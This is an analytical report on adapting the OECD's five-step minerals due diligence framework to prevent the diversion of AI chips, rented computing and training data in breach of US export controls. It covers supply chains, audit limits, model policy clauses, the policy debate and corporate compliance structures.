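# OECD Five-Step Due Diligence for AI Chips and Training Data, and Whether Its Audits Can Detect Diversion

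## The five steps, the chip trade and the trade in training data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, uses "due diligence" to mean the continuing work by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for harm linked to its business and its trading partners. It has developed the idea most fully for minerals, with a five-step procedure that helps companies avoid buying metals whose extraction or trade supports armed groups, a problem known as conflict finance.

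Sellers of AI chips face a similar problem. Diversion is the movement of a controlled good, or of its use, to an unauthorised person, place or purpose. It becomes capability diversion when the recipient gains the ability to train or run AI, whether through chips, rented computing, data or the outputs of somebody else's model. The OECD's procedure is an obvious candidate for companies that want to prevent this, because it is about fifteen years old, is known in many industries and includes an independent audit. It is unclear whether that audit can catch people who divert chips, because under the minerals model an auditor checks whether a company's sourcing procedures meet a standard, and these people take care to make the procedures look sound.

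No government or standards body appears to have adopted the five steps as a defence against diversion. Applying them to chips and training data is therefore an analogy, and it does not replace any existing requirement of export law.

### Where the minerals guidance came from

The guidance grew out of the wars in the Great Lakes region of Africa, where armed groups drew part of their income from mines and trade routes. In a review for its governing Council, OECD (2022) traced the work to a call by the United Nations Security Council for responsible business conduct in countries with weak governance. The OECD responded in 2006 with a general risk-awareness tool for multinational companies. Three years later, its investment and development committees decided to write narrower, more practical guidance for companies that buy minerals from conflict areas.

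Eleven African states, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda, took part in drafting the first edition of the guidance, along with industry, civil society and the United Nations (OECD, 2011). The participants met twice in Paris and once in Nairobi. The eleven states endorsed the text in Lusaka in December 2010, and OECD ministers adopted a Recommendation on it on 25 May 2011. At the adoption, Brazil stated for the record that the guidance was based on experience in the Great Lakes region and that companies should look to United Nations decisions before treating other places as conflict zones. Brazil's concern was about geography, but applying the model to a different product requires at least as much care.

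The guidance expanded in 2012 with a supplement on gold. Some readers thought it covered only tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold because the introduction mentioned no other minerals, so the two committees approved small edits in October 2015 to correct that misreading. The third edition came out in April 2016, according to LandLinks, a website on land and resource governance. On its page for that edition, the OECD presents the text as guidance for all minerals and for any company that might source them from a conflict-affected or high-risk area.

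The guidance itself is voluntary, but governments have based laws on it. Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act requires listed companies to disclose their due diligence on the four original minerals, and since January 2021 a European Union regulation has required importers of those minerals to follow the five steps. The OECD reported that 47 governments had committed to promoting the guidance by 2022, though more than a third of them either did not answer its questionnaire or left minerals out of their answers.

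Uptake by companies is harder to judge. Many trade bodies require their members to carry out due diligence, and according to the OECD these bodies cover about 85% of tin output, 90% of gold refining and 95% of tantalum output. Yet when the OECD reviewed company disclosures, only 31% of smelters and refiners in these four metals showed meaningful uptake in 2018, up from 9% in 2014. The coverage figures are based on trade bodies' rules and the uptake figures on companies' own accounts of their conduct, and neither set measures how much money still reaches armed groups.

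### What each step asks of a company

In Step 1, the company sets up management systems. It adopts a supply chain policy, for which the guidance offers a model text, and tells its suppliers and the public about it. It makes staff responsible for carrying out the policy and writes the policy into supplier contracts. It also sets up supply chain controls, which can be a chain of custody (a record of who held an item at each stage), a traceability system, or just a list of upstream firms. A grievance mechanism, run by the company or the whole industry, serves as an early-warning system.

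In Step 2, the company identifies and assesses risks. It checks what it knows of its supply chain for red flags, which are facts about a trading partner or transaction that oblige it to inquire further. If it finds one, according to an OECD summary, it maps the circumstances of the flagged operation, supply chain or business partner and ranks the risks.

In Step 3, the company responds to its findings. Staff report them to senior management, which can keep trading while it reduces the risk in measurable ways, suspend trade while it does so, or drop the supplier. The OECD ties the choice partly to the company's leverage over the supplier, since a large customer can press for changes that a small one often cannot. The company tracks whether its measures work and reassesses the facts when circumstances change.

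In Step 4, companies at certain points in the supply chain have independent auditors examine their due diligence practices. For tin, tantalum and tungsten, those companies are the smelters and refiners. They are audited because they form a control point, a stage with few enough firms that checking them covers most of the trade. OECD's *Due diligence essentials for responsible minerals* (2026) describes a trade in which miners, local buyers, exporters and international traders supply a relatively small number of refiners, who handle the largest volumes. This is a process audit because the auditor examines the refiner's procedure.

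In Step 5, the company reports publicly on its due diligence policies and practices. It may do this in an annual or sustainability report that it already produces.

### The OECD's other guidance, for AI

In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), which is easy to confuse with the minerals guidance. It applies the OECD's general six-step framework for business conduct to AI. A company embeds responsible conduct in its policies and management systems; identifies and assesses harms; stops, prevents or reduces them; tracks the results; communicates what it has done; and provides remedy, or helps others provide it, where it has caused or contributed to harm. This guidance is voluntary too. According to the OECD's AI policy blog, its backers include all OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the European Union.

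The six steps include one for remedy, which the minerals framework does not have, but none for an audit. Under the fourth step, tracking, the OECD suggests "periodic internal or third-party reviews or audits" as one way for a company to follow its own progress. A company could complete all six steps without using an outside auditor. This is a serious loss for anyone worried about diversion, because the minerals model at least brings in someone from outside the company.

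The document covers more hardware firms than one might expect but gives them rather little guidance. The OECD sorts companies into suppliers of inputs, companies that develop or operate AI systems, and users. Semiconductor manufacturers and distributors count as suppliers, as do cloud and computing providers. The document does not cover component manufacturing or the mining of raw materials, such as the tantalum used in servers. For mining, a note refers readers to the minerals guidance.

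The OECD says input suppliers should find out which of their business partners develop AI, get an initial idea of what those partners are building, and question any that screening marks as high-risk. It acknowledges that most of its examples concern developers, so a chip seller will get more from the advice addressed to all companies. That advice includes screening customers before accepting them and staying in touch with "sales partners", the firms that buy, integrate and resell a product. It also covers leverage after a sale, when a seller can still withhold customer support or updates.

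The OECD gives semiconductor manufacturers as examples of control points, along with foundation models and very large online platforms. It reasons that a company can gain "some comfort" by checking the due diligence of these few firms, without examining everyone else. How much comfort depends a good deal on which harm the company is concerned about, as the route of a chip will show.

The OECD covers misuse more fully, mostly as a task for companies that develop or operate AI systems. It warns that malicious actors, public and private, can put harmless designs to harmful use, and it lists model theft among the risks to consider before release. It suggests that developers flag high-risk sales for closer study, where convenient through the compliance process they already run for export controls and sanctions. It also mentions hourly limits on how many outputs a customer can draw, and know-your-customer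 (KYC) checks, which establish a buyer's identity, owners, business and intended use. These measures would all help against diversion, but the OECD does not address them to chip distributors, and it gives no procedure for finding out where a chip went after its sale.

For data suppliers, the concern is instead upstream, with how the data was produced. In one OECD scenario, a company buys skin cancer images to train a diagnostic system. The seller's workers have labelled thousands of images, some of them graphic, and many report damage to their mental health, but the seller offers them no support. The OECD reasons that the buyer has not caused this harm but is directly linked to it, and that its involvement may become contribution if it keeps buying and does nothing. The document also encourages companies to record where their data came from and how they processed it, so that auditors have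 records to examine. It does not address datasets that reach the wrong buyer.

OECD Watch, a civil society network that campaigned for two years for a stronger text, called the final guidance disappointing. It mainly objects that the document does not name the range of harm that AI can do to people and the environment. It also objects that the OECD overlooks governments as users, and possible "mis-users", of AI in repressive states, and only hints at the gaps in rival standards on remedy and on consulting the people affected. The network still values the guidance for applying the six steps to AI and for covering suppliers and users as well as developers.

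The complaint about harms is fair but slightly overstated. The OECD says it avoided a fixed list of risks so that the text would not become outdated. But it reproduces examples of high-risk uses from other frameworks, such as policing and border control, and names intelligence agencies among the types of users to consider. The complaint about governments is more relevant to diversion, because the recipient that export controls aim to exclude is often a state or a company working for one. OECD Watch does not list the missing audit step among the key gaps it identifies.

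### From chip designer to data centre

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs its processors but does not manufacture them. It sends the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC of Taiwan usually makes the most advanced AI chips. The foundry or a specialist packaging firm then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory, made mainly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The finished part goes to a server builder such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro, which mounts it in a machine with a power supply, cooling and network connections. One common server design holds eight AI chips.

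After that the routes divide. The largest cloud companies buy directly from the server builders. Smaller customers tend to buy through a distributor, which holds stock and extends credit, and then a reseller, which configures and delivers the machines. The servers end up in a data centre, whose operator may own them or may rent floor space to another firm that does. The owner may in turn rent out the servers' computing power by the hour to customers who never see the hardware.

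In the mineral trade, metal reaches the refiner after it has left the mine, so an auditor at the refinery looks back towards the place where the harm occurs. Chips, however, pass through the designer and the foundry before anyone has had a chance to divert them. An auditor at TSMC could account for a very large share of the world's advanced AI chips on the day they left the building, but would not learn who held them a year later. Semiconductor manufacturers do fit the OECD's description of a control point, because they are a small number of firms that deal with many others. But the firms worth checking for diversion are the distributors, resellers and data centre operators further down the chain, and there are far more of them.

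Chips are easier to trace than ore because a processor stays a single object and its maker can give it a serial number. The OECD notes that commodity traders blend minerals from different origins to suit their customers. After smelting, nobody can easily tell the sources apart. The advantage of chips shrinks when hardware is resold. In the gold trade, sellers have passed off newly mined metal as recycled to hide where it came from. Sellers of used servers don't need such a disguise, but each resale adds an owner whom the original seller never screened.

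Diversion can also happen while every server stays at its documented location, because the operator can rent computing power to a forbidden customer.

### What US export controls forbid

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology to certain destinations, users or uses without a government licence. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge of the controls on AI chips. BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations, decides on licence applications, keeps a list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods, and investigates breaches. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to send chips above set performance levels, and servers containing them, to China and a number of other countries. The requirement applies to the first shipment out of the United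 States, to later shipments between foreign countries, and in some cases to a handover within a single country. It also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so a processor that has travelled only from Taiwan to Malaysia can still fall under US law. Companies with headquarters in China are still subject to the requirement when they buy through a branch in another country.

BIS has revised the chip rules many times, changing both the thresholds and the treatment of particular countries, so a seller has to check the version in force on the day of each shipment. The rules also leave less room for gradual improvement than the OECD's steps, under which a company that finds a problem and works on it is following the guidance. Under export law, a seller that ships without a required licence can face a civil penalty even if it did not know where the goods would end up, and a seller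 that knows a violation is about to occur may not go ahead with the sale.

### From source to training set

Training data also has a supply chain, though a looser one. It starts with a source, such as a website, a publisher's archive, a hospital's records or the messages that people type into a chatbot. A collector gathers the material by copying web pages automatically, buying licences or recording the users of its own service. Annotators then label it, for example by marking what an image shows or judging which of two answers is better. The OECD reports that these workers face low wages, long hours and distress from harmful content. A broker may buy collections from several suppliers and sell licences to the combined set. Finally, the model developer filters what it has bought, mixes it with its own material and trains on the mixture. Large developers often fill several of these roles themselves.

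Training data can also come from another model. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, and it can transfer some of the older model's abilities. The "supplier" may then be a company that sells access to its model for ordinary use and does not know that a customer is collecting the outputs as training data.

BIS cannot regulate much of the trade in training data, because published information is generally not subject to the export regulations. This trade also leaves weaker physical traces than the chip trade. A server diverted to a forbidden buyer is missing from where it should be, which an inspector can in principle notice. But a broker who sells a dataset to a forbidden buyer still has it, as do the collector and the annotation firm if they kept their copies. The data is even harder to trace once a developer has trained a model on it, because the model's numerical weights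 contain no list of the training material. Membership inference, which OECD mentions in connection with privacy, tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, but its results are often uncertain and the tester must already have a candidate record.

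## Choosing the harm to screen for: armed-group finance or diverted capability

The policy a company adopts in Step 1 sets the standard for all later steps. The OECD provides a model policy for minerals in Annex II of its guidance, but none for chips or data. A seller of chips cannot just replace "minerals" with "chips" in that text, because the harm lies at the other end of the supply chain.

### What Annex II forbids, and how quickly a company must act

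Annex II is a model policy of fourteen paragraphs, written in the first person plural so that a company can adopt it whole and copy it into its contracts. It centres on "direct or indirect support" to non-state armed groups. Support includes any purchase of minerals from such a group, any payment to it and any gift of equipment or logistical help, though the list is not exhaustive. Dealing with the group's affiliates, such as local traders who work directly with it, also counts.

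The ban concerns groups that illegally control mines, transport routes or trading points, or that illegally tax or extort the people who use them. Control includes deciding who may enter a mine and holding an ownership share, open or hidden, in the mining company. Companies consult UN Security Council resolutions to identify non-state armed groups.

Support to armed groups is one of two risks that require a company to suspend or end dealings with a supplier immediately. The other is serious abuse, which includes torture, forced labour, the worst forms of child labour, widespread sexual violence and war crimes. The company must act once it identifies a "reasonable risk" that the supplier buys from, or has links to, someone responsible for either. It must do so even without proof, and even if the supplier has not paid anyone itself.

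Companies have time to address other risks. If soldiers or private guards extort money at a mine, the company agrees a plan with its suppliers to reduce the problem. It has six months from the plan's adoption to achieve a significant, measurable improvement. If it fails, it suspends trade with the supplier for at least three months or ends the relationship. The same timetable applies to bribery, money laundering, unpaid taxes and false statements about where minerals came from.

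A buyer must stop buying at once if rebels at a roadblock take a share of every sack of ore, but has six months if government soldiers do the same. The OECD's reasoning seems to be that soldiers are supposed to keep order and protect workers at a mine, and that pressure may return them to that role. Requiring buyers to leave immediately would also deprive many people of income. At least 45 million people depend on small-scale mining, according to the OECD.

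The six months allowed for false statements of origin are the hardest part to apply to the chip trade, because chips are often diverted through a false statement about their destination. False papers for minerals can hide anything from unpaid tax to a rebel-controlled mine.

### Two harms that run in opposite directions

| | Conflict finance | Capability diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm arises | At or near the mine, before the company buys | At the destination, after the company sells |
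| What an investigator follows | The payment | The good, or its use |
| Whom the company screens | Suppliers | Customers, and their customers |
| Who suffers | Miners and people living nearby | People whom the recipient's armed forces may threaten |
| Who might complain | Miners, villagers, local campaigners | Rarely anyone involved in the sale |
| How the harm grows | Roughly with each payment | Faster once the recipient can train large models |
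| Whether a company can reverse it | No, but the support ends when payments end | Partly for chips, hardly at all for models and data |

In the mineral trade, the buyer's money causes harm when it passes back through traders to the armed group at the mine. When chips are diverted, the money that reaches the seller may come from a legitimate source. Payment records still help, since a payer other than the declared customer is a warning sign, but an auditor who finds every invoice in order has learned little about where the servers are.

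The direction of trade also changes what a company can do about a problem. A refiner can threaten to withhold its next order for as long as the relationship lasts, but a chip seller has most of its leverage before it ships. If it keeps shipping during six months of mitigation, six months' worth of servers may be diverted and never recovered.

Complaints are a useful source of information about mines. The OECD cites an International Labour Organization estimate that more than a million children do hazardous work in mines and quarries, and it describes communities that lose their land and livelihoods. These people, or others on their behalf, can use the grievance mechanism that Step 1 requires. In a diversion, however, the seller and the broker get paid and the recipient gets computing power, so they have little reason to complain. A whistle-blower may still come forward, but the people at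 risk have no part in the sale and will probably never hear of it.

Outsiders therefore work from indirect signs. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) used customs statistics to show that China reported 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reported sending to China. China records the country of manufacture and Taiwan records the country to which it ships, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence, but units from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests AI hardware. From their wider data, the analysts estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power ended up in China.

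They overstate the case by calling the public figures infallible, since they also say that import and export records never quite match. Even so, the gap is hard to explain without a large trade through third countries. But customs totals don't show which company's customer was responsible, and a company needs to know that before it can act.

Sellers may not know whether their chips are being diverted either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to express certainty that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* reports that when lawmakers questioned him for nearly twelve hours on 1 December 2026, he mostly answered that he did not recall or did not know. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he did maintain that one customer, the Singapore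 company Megaspeed, had not diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies the week before, after an investigation into whether it supplied computing power to Chinese customers. Whoever is right about Megaspeed, a seller's confidence is poor evidence unless somebody has checked the hardware.

The two harms also build up differently. Each payment to an armed group adds a little to its income. A single diverted chip adds almost nothing to a country's ability to train large AI models, but several thousand connected chips may add a great deal. US rules reflect this difference. A November 2026 rule on computing power for Chinese companies applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed,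 in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s.

Capability does not jump at the 760th chip, and fewer chips can still run a model that somebody else has trained. But the example shows why small losses matter. If twenty resellers each lose track of five eight-chip servers, one recipient could collect 800 chips, while each reseller would see only a minor discrepancy in its own records.

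Neither harm is easy to undo. An armed group keeps the rifles it has bought, but it needs new income and suffers when buyers leave. Diverted chips keep working for years without further contact with the seller. An enforcement agency might seize them, but by then the recipient may have trained a model and copied it elsewhere. Rented computing is easier to stop because providers can in principle cut off a customer in real time (Tang and Tran 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*), although the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

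### What an auditor can count

Ore is fungible, meaning one tonne can replace another of the same grade. Suppose a refiner buys 1,000 tonnes with certificates for 1,000 tonnes, but 40 tonnes came from a mine under rebel control. The weights match, and the certificates may even be genuine, because a trader can attach a real certificate to the wrong ore. Once the refiner has blended the lot, nobody can pick out the 40 tonnes. The auditor's best hope is to check earlier in the supply chain, for instance for a certified mine that sells more than it could have dug.

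Suppose a data centre has papers for 1,000 servers but an inspector finds only 960. The serial numbers show which forty are missing. If the operator borrows forty similar machines for the visit, their serial numbers will not match the papers unless somebody has also forged the labels. Because chips can be identified individually, they allow physical verification, a check that the goods are present, genuine and held by the declared user. This requires a site visit, since an auditor who only read the papers would find all 1,000 servers in order.

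Physical verification is much less useful when the operator rents out its machines. All 1,000 servers can be in their racks, with the right numbers, while forty of them run jobs for a prohibited customer in another country. In response, BIS has brought its rules on remote access closer to those on shipment, as it explained when announcing the November rule (BIS 2026). The auditor needs account records, which may be quite good because providers already measure usage for billing. But Tang and Tran also cite reports of Chinese customers who hid their identities behind intermediaries, and even exact usage records are of little help if the name on the account is false.

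An auditor cannot detect diverted data by counting files, because a buyer that passes on copies of 40 of its 1,000 files still has all 1,000. The auditor needs a record of the transfer or has to find the copy with someone who shouldn't have it. A promise to "know where our products are" therefore means very little for datasets, although it is a definite commitment for servers.

### Example clauses for chips and for data

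The clauses below illustrate how a company might adapt Annex II. They have no official standing, and a company would need legal advice before using them.

*Illustration: chips*

> (1) We will not tolerate any direct or indirect support to diversion. Support includes selling, leasing, servicing, financing or transporting controlled chips for a restricted party or anyone acting on its behalf. A restricted party is anyone we cannot legally supply with the item on the day of the transaction because export law requires a licence we do not hold. (2) We will immediately suspend shipments and technical support to a customer where we identify a reasonable risk that it is supplying, or has links to, a restricted party. False statements about the end user, refusal to name the installation site and failure to produce delivered servers for inspection each count as such a risk. (3) Where a customer's records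 are incomplete but we find no sign of concealment, we will agree a plan to correct them within thirty days. We will ship nothing to the customer during that time and will end the relationship if the plan fails. (4) We will require distributors, resellers and data centre operators to accept these terms and pass them on to their own customers. Operators that rent out computing power must also certify that they do not provide it to restricted parties.

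*Illustration: data and model outputs*

> 5. We will not supply training data, or model outputs in quantities suited to training, to anyone excluded by law, by our agreements with the sources of the data, or by the published list attached to this policy (an "excluded recipient").
>
> 6. We will immediately close a customer's access if we identify a reasonable risk that it is passing data to an excluded recipient or collecting outputs for distillation without permission. We will demand deletion of any copies, and will describe a deletion as verified only if we have verified it.
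>
> 7. If a customer's security is weak but we find no sign that data has leaked, we will let it use the data only on our own systems, without downloads, until it corrects the weakness.

The chip clauses take much of their content from BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS advises exporters to obtain signed certifications from customers, have customers pass the export rules on to later buyers, and ask cloud providers whether they train models for companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. It warns that a customer's unwillingness to attest may be a red flag, and that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement.

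The biggest change from Annex II is the timing. Clause 2 moves false statements from the six-month tier to immediate suspension. Clause 3 keeps a repair period, but only for untidy records and only while shipments stop. The thirty-day period is a guess at how long a competent warehouse would need, and a company could defend a different number. Clause 7 lets trade continue during repairs because the data stays with the seller.

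Clause 1 refers to the law in force so that the company does not have to rewrite its policy each time the list of destinations changes. Less law applies to clause 5, so the company has to decide for itself whom to exclude and publish its decision. A server manufacturer may need two policies, with Annex II for the tantalum it buys and something like clauses 1 to 4 for the machines it sells.

### Whether governments should control capability at all

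Hardly anybody defends paying a militia that runs a mine. Several governments from outside the OECD support its Recommendation, and the UN Security Council identifies the armed groups in its resolutions. The chip restrictions that matter most come from the United States alone, which keeps revising them. It issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. In November it extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur could buy chips without a licence on 18 November and need one on 19 November, even though its business had not changed.

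Americans broadly agree on the aim. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both calling chip diversion a threat to national security. Huang told Congress that national security must set the boundaries. The disagreement is about where to set those boundaries and whether they achieve anything.

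The security case starts with how China's armed forces use advanced chips. According to BIS, they use them to speed up military decisions and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and to improve calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for the AI developer Anthropic, said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and likened selling H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison is poor because most uses of an AI chip are civilian. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. Its commercial interest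 does not make the argument wrong, but the argument needs evidence that the controls keep a useful amount of computing power from China.

Some evidence points that way. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November 2026 that tighter access to American chips and model outputs threatened methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) reported that Chinese analysts conceded stricter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing. That article appeared in the Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper with little reason to make American policy look effective.

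*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, estimates the effect by comparing the installed computing capacity of the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement raises the US lead in 2027 from six times to twelve times. By 2030, the lead under strict enforcement is 17 times if China struggles to make its own chips and five times if it succeeds. Under a looser policy that lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the lead is five times and three times in the same two cases. These model results depend on assumptions about factories that China has yet to build. If the results are right, controls help in both cases, but far less if Chinese production grows quickly.

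That possibility is central to Huang's objection. He argues that restrictions could give Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a protected home market, while licensed sales would preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia would profit from those sales, but others share his concern about incentives. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expected the curbs to hurt in the short term and to give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips.

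The claim about influence looks weaker. Tang and Tran found no sign that permission to sell H200s had slowed China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing was reportedly approving imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought domestic chips. The permission could have brought China nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year.

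*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues instead that the controls are aimed at the wrong thing. Smugglers get around them, and developers increasingly improve AI through better algorithms, which export controls cannot stop. The paper cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals despite limited computing power. This is a good reason to doubt that chip controls can stop Chinese progress, but they may still make a difference, since a developer with more chips can use the better algorithms too. Chatham House still supports control, and recommends adding checks on who uses cloud computing and limits on the queries that users can send to advanced models, which would require a seller to do much more than track hardware.

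The purpose of the controls remains unsettled. Tang and Tran ask whether Washington wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely influence how it develops. The answer affects how good an audit has to be. An audit that catches half of all diversions is worth having if the aim is to slow China down, because each catch delays the recipient, but the half it misses may be enough to exceed a firm cap.

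A company uneasy about enforcing one government's list could define the harm by use instead, and refuse to supply anyone who would use its chips for war crimes or weapons of mass destruction. That policy would be closer to Annex II's treatment of serious abuses, and more governments would probably support it, but it would be much harder to check. An inspector can visit an address, but inside China a buyer can redirect chips after import and hide the real user behind a shell company. A ban on certain uses can only supplement a policy based on export law, because the company would still have to obey the licence rules.

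Auditors can also get less help when local officials don't share the goal of the audit. Eleven African governments worked on the minerals guidance, so a refiner's auditor can appeal to commitments that local officials share. A chip auditor in Malaysia or Thailand may be asking about a sale that broke American rules but no local law, which gives officials there less reason to share their records.

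## Setting up management systems and custody records for chips

A diversion policy has little effect unless somebody in the company can enforce it, so Step 1 also calls for responsible staff, supply chain controls, contract terms and a channel for complaints. A chip company has to direct all of these at its customers.

The policy differs with the company's place in the supply chain. A designer such as Nvidia often has no contract with the final user, so its policy has to bind the server builders and distributors in between. A server builder knows the serial number and delivery address of every machine it ships, and can commit to keeping both up to date. A distributor mainly needs to decide which resellers it will supply and what they must first tell it about their buyers.

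### Who the compliance staff answer to

A salesperson on commission loses money when compliance staff stop a shipment. If those staff report to the head of sales, they will be under pressure to accept a weak explanation from a large customer, especially near the end of a quarter. They need the power to hold an order without the sales department's consent, their pay should not depend on revenue, and nobody whose deals they can block should be able to fire them.

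The pressure can also come from senior executives. US prosecutors have charged people including a co-founder of Super Micro, who pleaded not guilty, and a former general manager of the company's Taiwan business over the alleged diversion of its servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Separating compliance from sales would not help much if both answered to an executive involved in diversion.

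Nvidia changed its compliance reporting lines twice in November 2026. First, its board set up a standing committee on national security and export controls, and the trade compliance team began reporting directly to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, as Estrada (2026) described in *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced the new post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board and oversee all of the company's compliance, including export controls. Nvidia was considering outside candidates.

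Under an earlier plan, Nvidia's new compliance chief would have reported through a board committee, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). Adrian Balfour, who runs the advisory firm Envorso, told reporters that a compliance officer normally reports to both the chief executive and the board. In his view, the critical question is which of the two can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. Nvidia did not respond when asked why this post and two new security posts all report to its chief executive.

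Nvidia's compliance officer may have to examine sales to a Singapore company that reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, says there is no evidence of diversion. The officer could hardly investigate freely if Huang alone controlled the officer's job. The board should hold that power, and Nvidia should say so publicly.

A small distributor cannot copy this structure. If it has one compliance officer and twelve salespeople, it may only be able to let the officer hold any order and require the owner to give written reasons for releasing it, so that an auditor can at least read those reasons.

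### Where to place the check

Smelters are few, deal directly with the suppliers an auditor wants to know about, and can refuse to buy from them. Parts of the chip trade are even more concentrated. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of dual-use equipment on the nuclear exporters' control list has six to 59 manufacturers.

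That concentration is mostly in chip manufacturing, so it is more useful for limiting production than for preventing diversion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls at chip fabrication, at distribution and at the point where users gain access, so that governments can halt very large training runs. A limit on production would serve that aim whoever bought the chips. But a company that wants to prevent diversion needs to know who the buyer is, and the firms that manufacture chips rarely do.

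| Stage | Number of firms | View of the end user | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Very few for advanced chips | Poor: it knows the designer | Very strong before manufacture, little afterwards |
| Chip designer | Few | Good on direct sales, otherwise partial | Strong: it can withhold future chips and software support |
| Server builder | A modest number, some very large | Good on direct sales, poor through distributors | Strong before delivery, some later through repairs |
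| Distributor | A few large ones | Poor: it mostly knows resellers | Strong over resellers |
| Reseller | Many, mostly small | Good, if it chooses to look | Weak: a buyer can go to another reseller |
| Data centre | Many | Good for the hardware, variable for those who rent it | Strong: it controls access to the machines |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a handful of large distributors, among them Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, seldom sell to end customers and mostly supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. An auditor could visit these three distributors in a month and learn the names of several hundred resellers, but still not know who was using the chips.

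Resellers are the weak stage because they deal with the end user and have the least to lose. Under current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they knew that the reseller intended to divert the goods. The reseller is liable even if it is foreign, because US export law still applies to the chips. But the United States may need another government's help to collect a fine or arrest anyone, and a firm with six employees and a rented office may have no assets worth pursuing. Its owners can also close it and open another. A large distributor can't do that as easily because it has contracts with many manufacturers to protect.

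No stage of the supply chain has both few firms and a clear view of every user. The best compromise is probably to audit the designers, server builders and large distributors, and to make them get the missing facts from resellers. A distributor can refuse to release a server until the reseller has named the end user and the installation address. It can also work with fewer resellers, which makes it easier to visit and supervise them. Dropping resellers will reduce sales in places where only small local firms know the market. Resellers may also fear that the distributor will use the end users' names to take over their customers. If that fear proves a serious obstacle, an independent auditor could hold the names.

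### Control at the foundry: TSMC and Huawei

Checks at the foundry can miss diversion, as they did when chips made by TSMC reached Huawei, which is on the US list of restricted organisations. TSMC reportedly made enough processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip, for more than a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators (Grunewald, 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*). TSMC's own controls did not uncover this. TechInsights, an independent research firm, examined a Huawei chip and found that it appeared to come from TSMC. TSMC then reported the matter to the US authorities, but it had already shipped millions of chips.

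CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, treats the case as an example of how Chinese firms can use shell companies and intermediary design firms to get around restrictions. The foundry held every one of these dies and still supplied a prohibited user, because it did not know who its customer was buying for.

A customer can also mislead a foundry about the chip itself. Before 2025, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. A designer could order a chip just under that transistor count and have a separate packaging company build it into a more powerful product, which the foundry might never see. The foundry's contract might forbid it to study the design file, and even if it did, it could not easily tell from the file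 how fast the finished chip would be.

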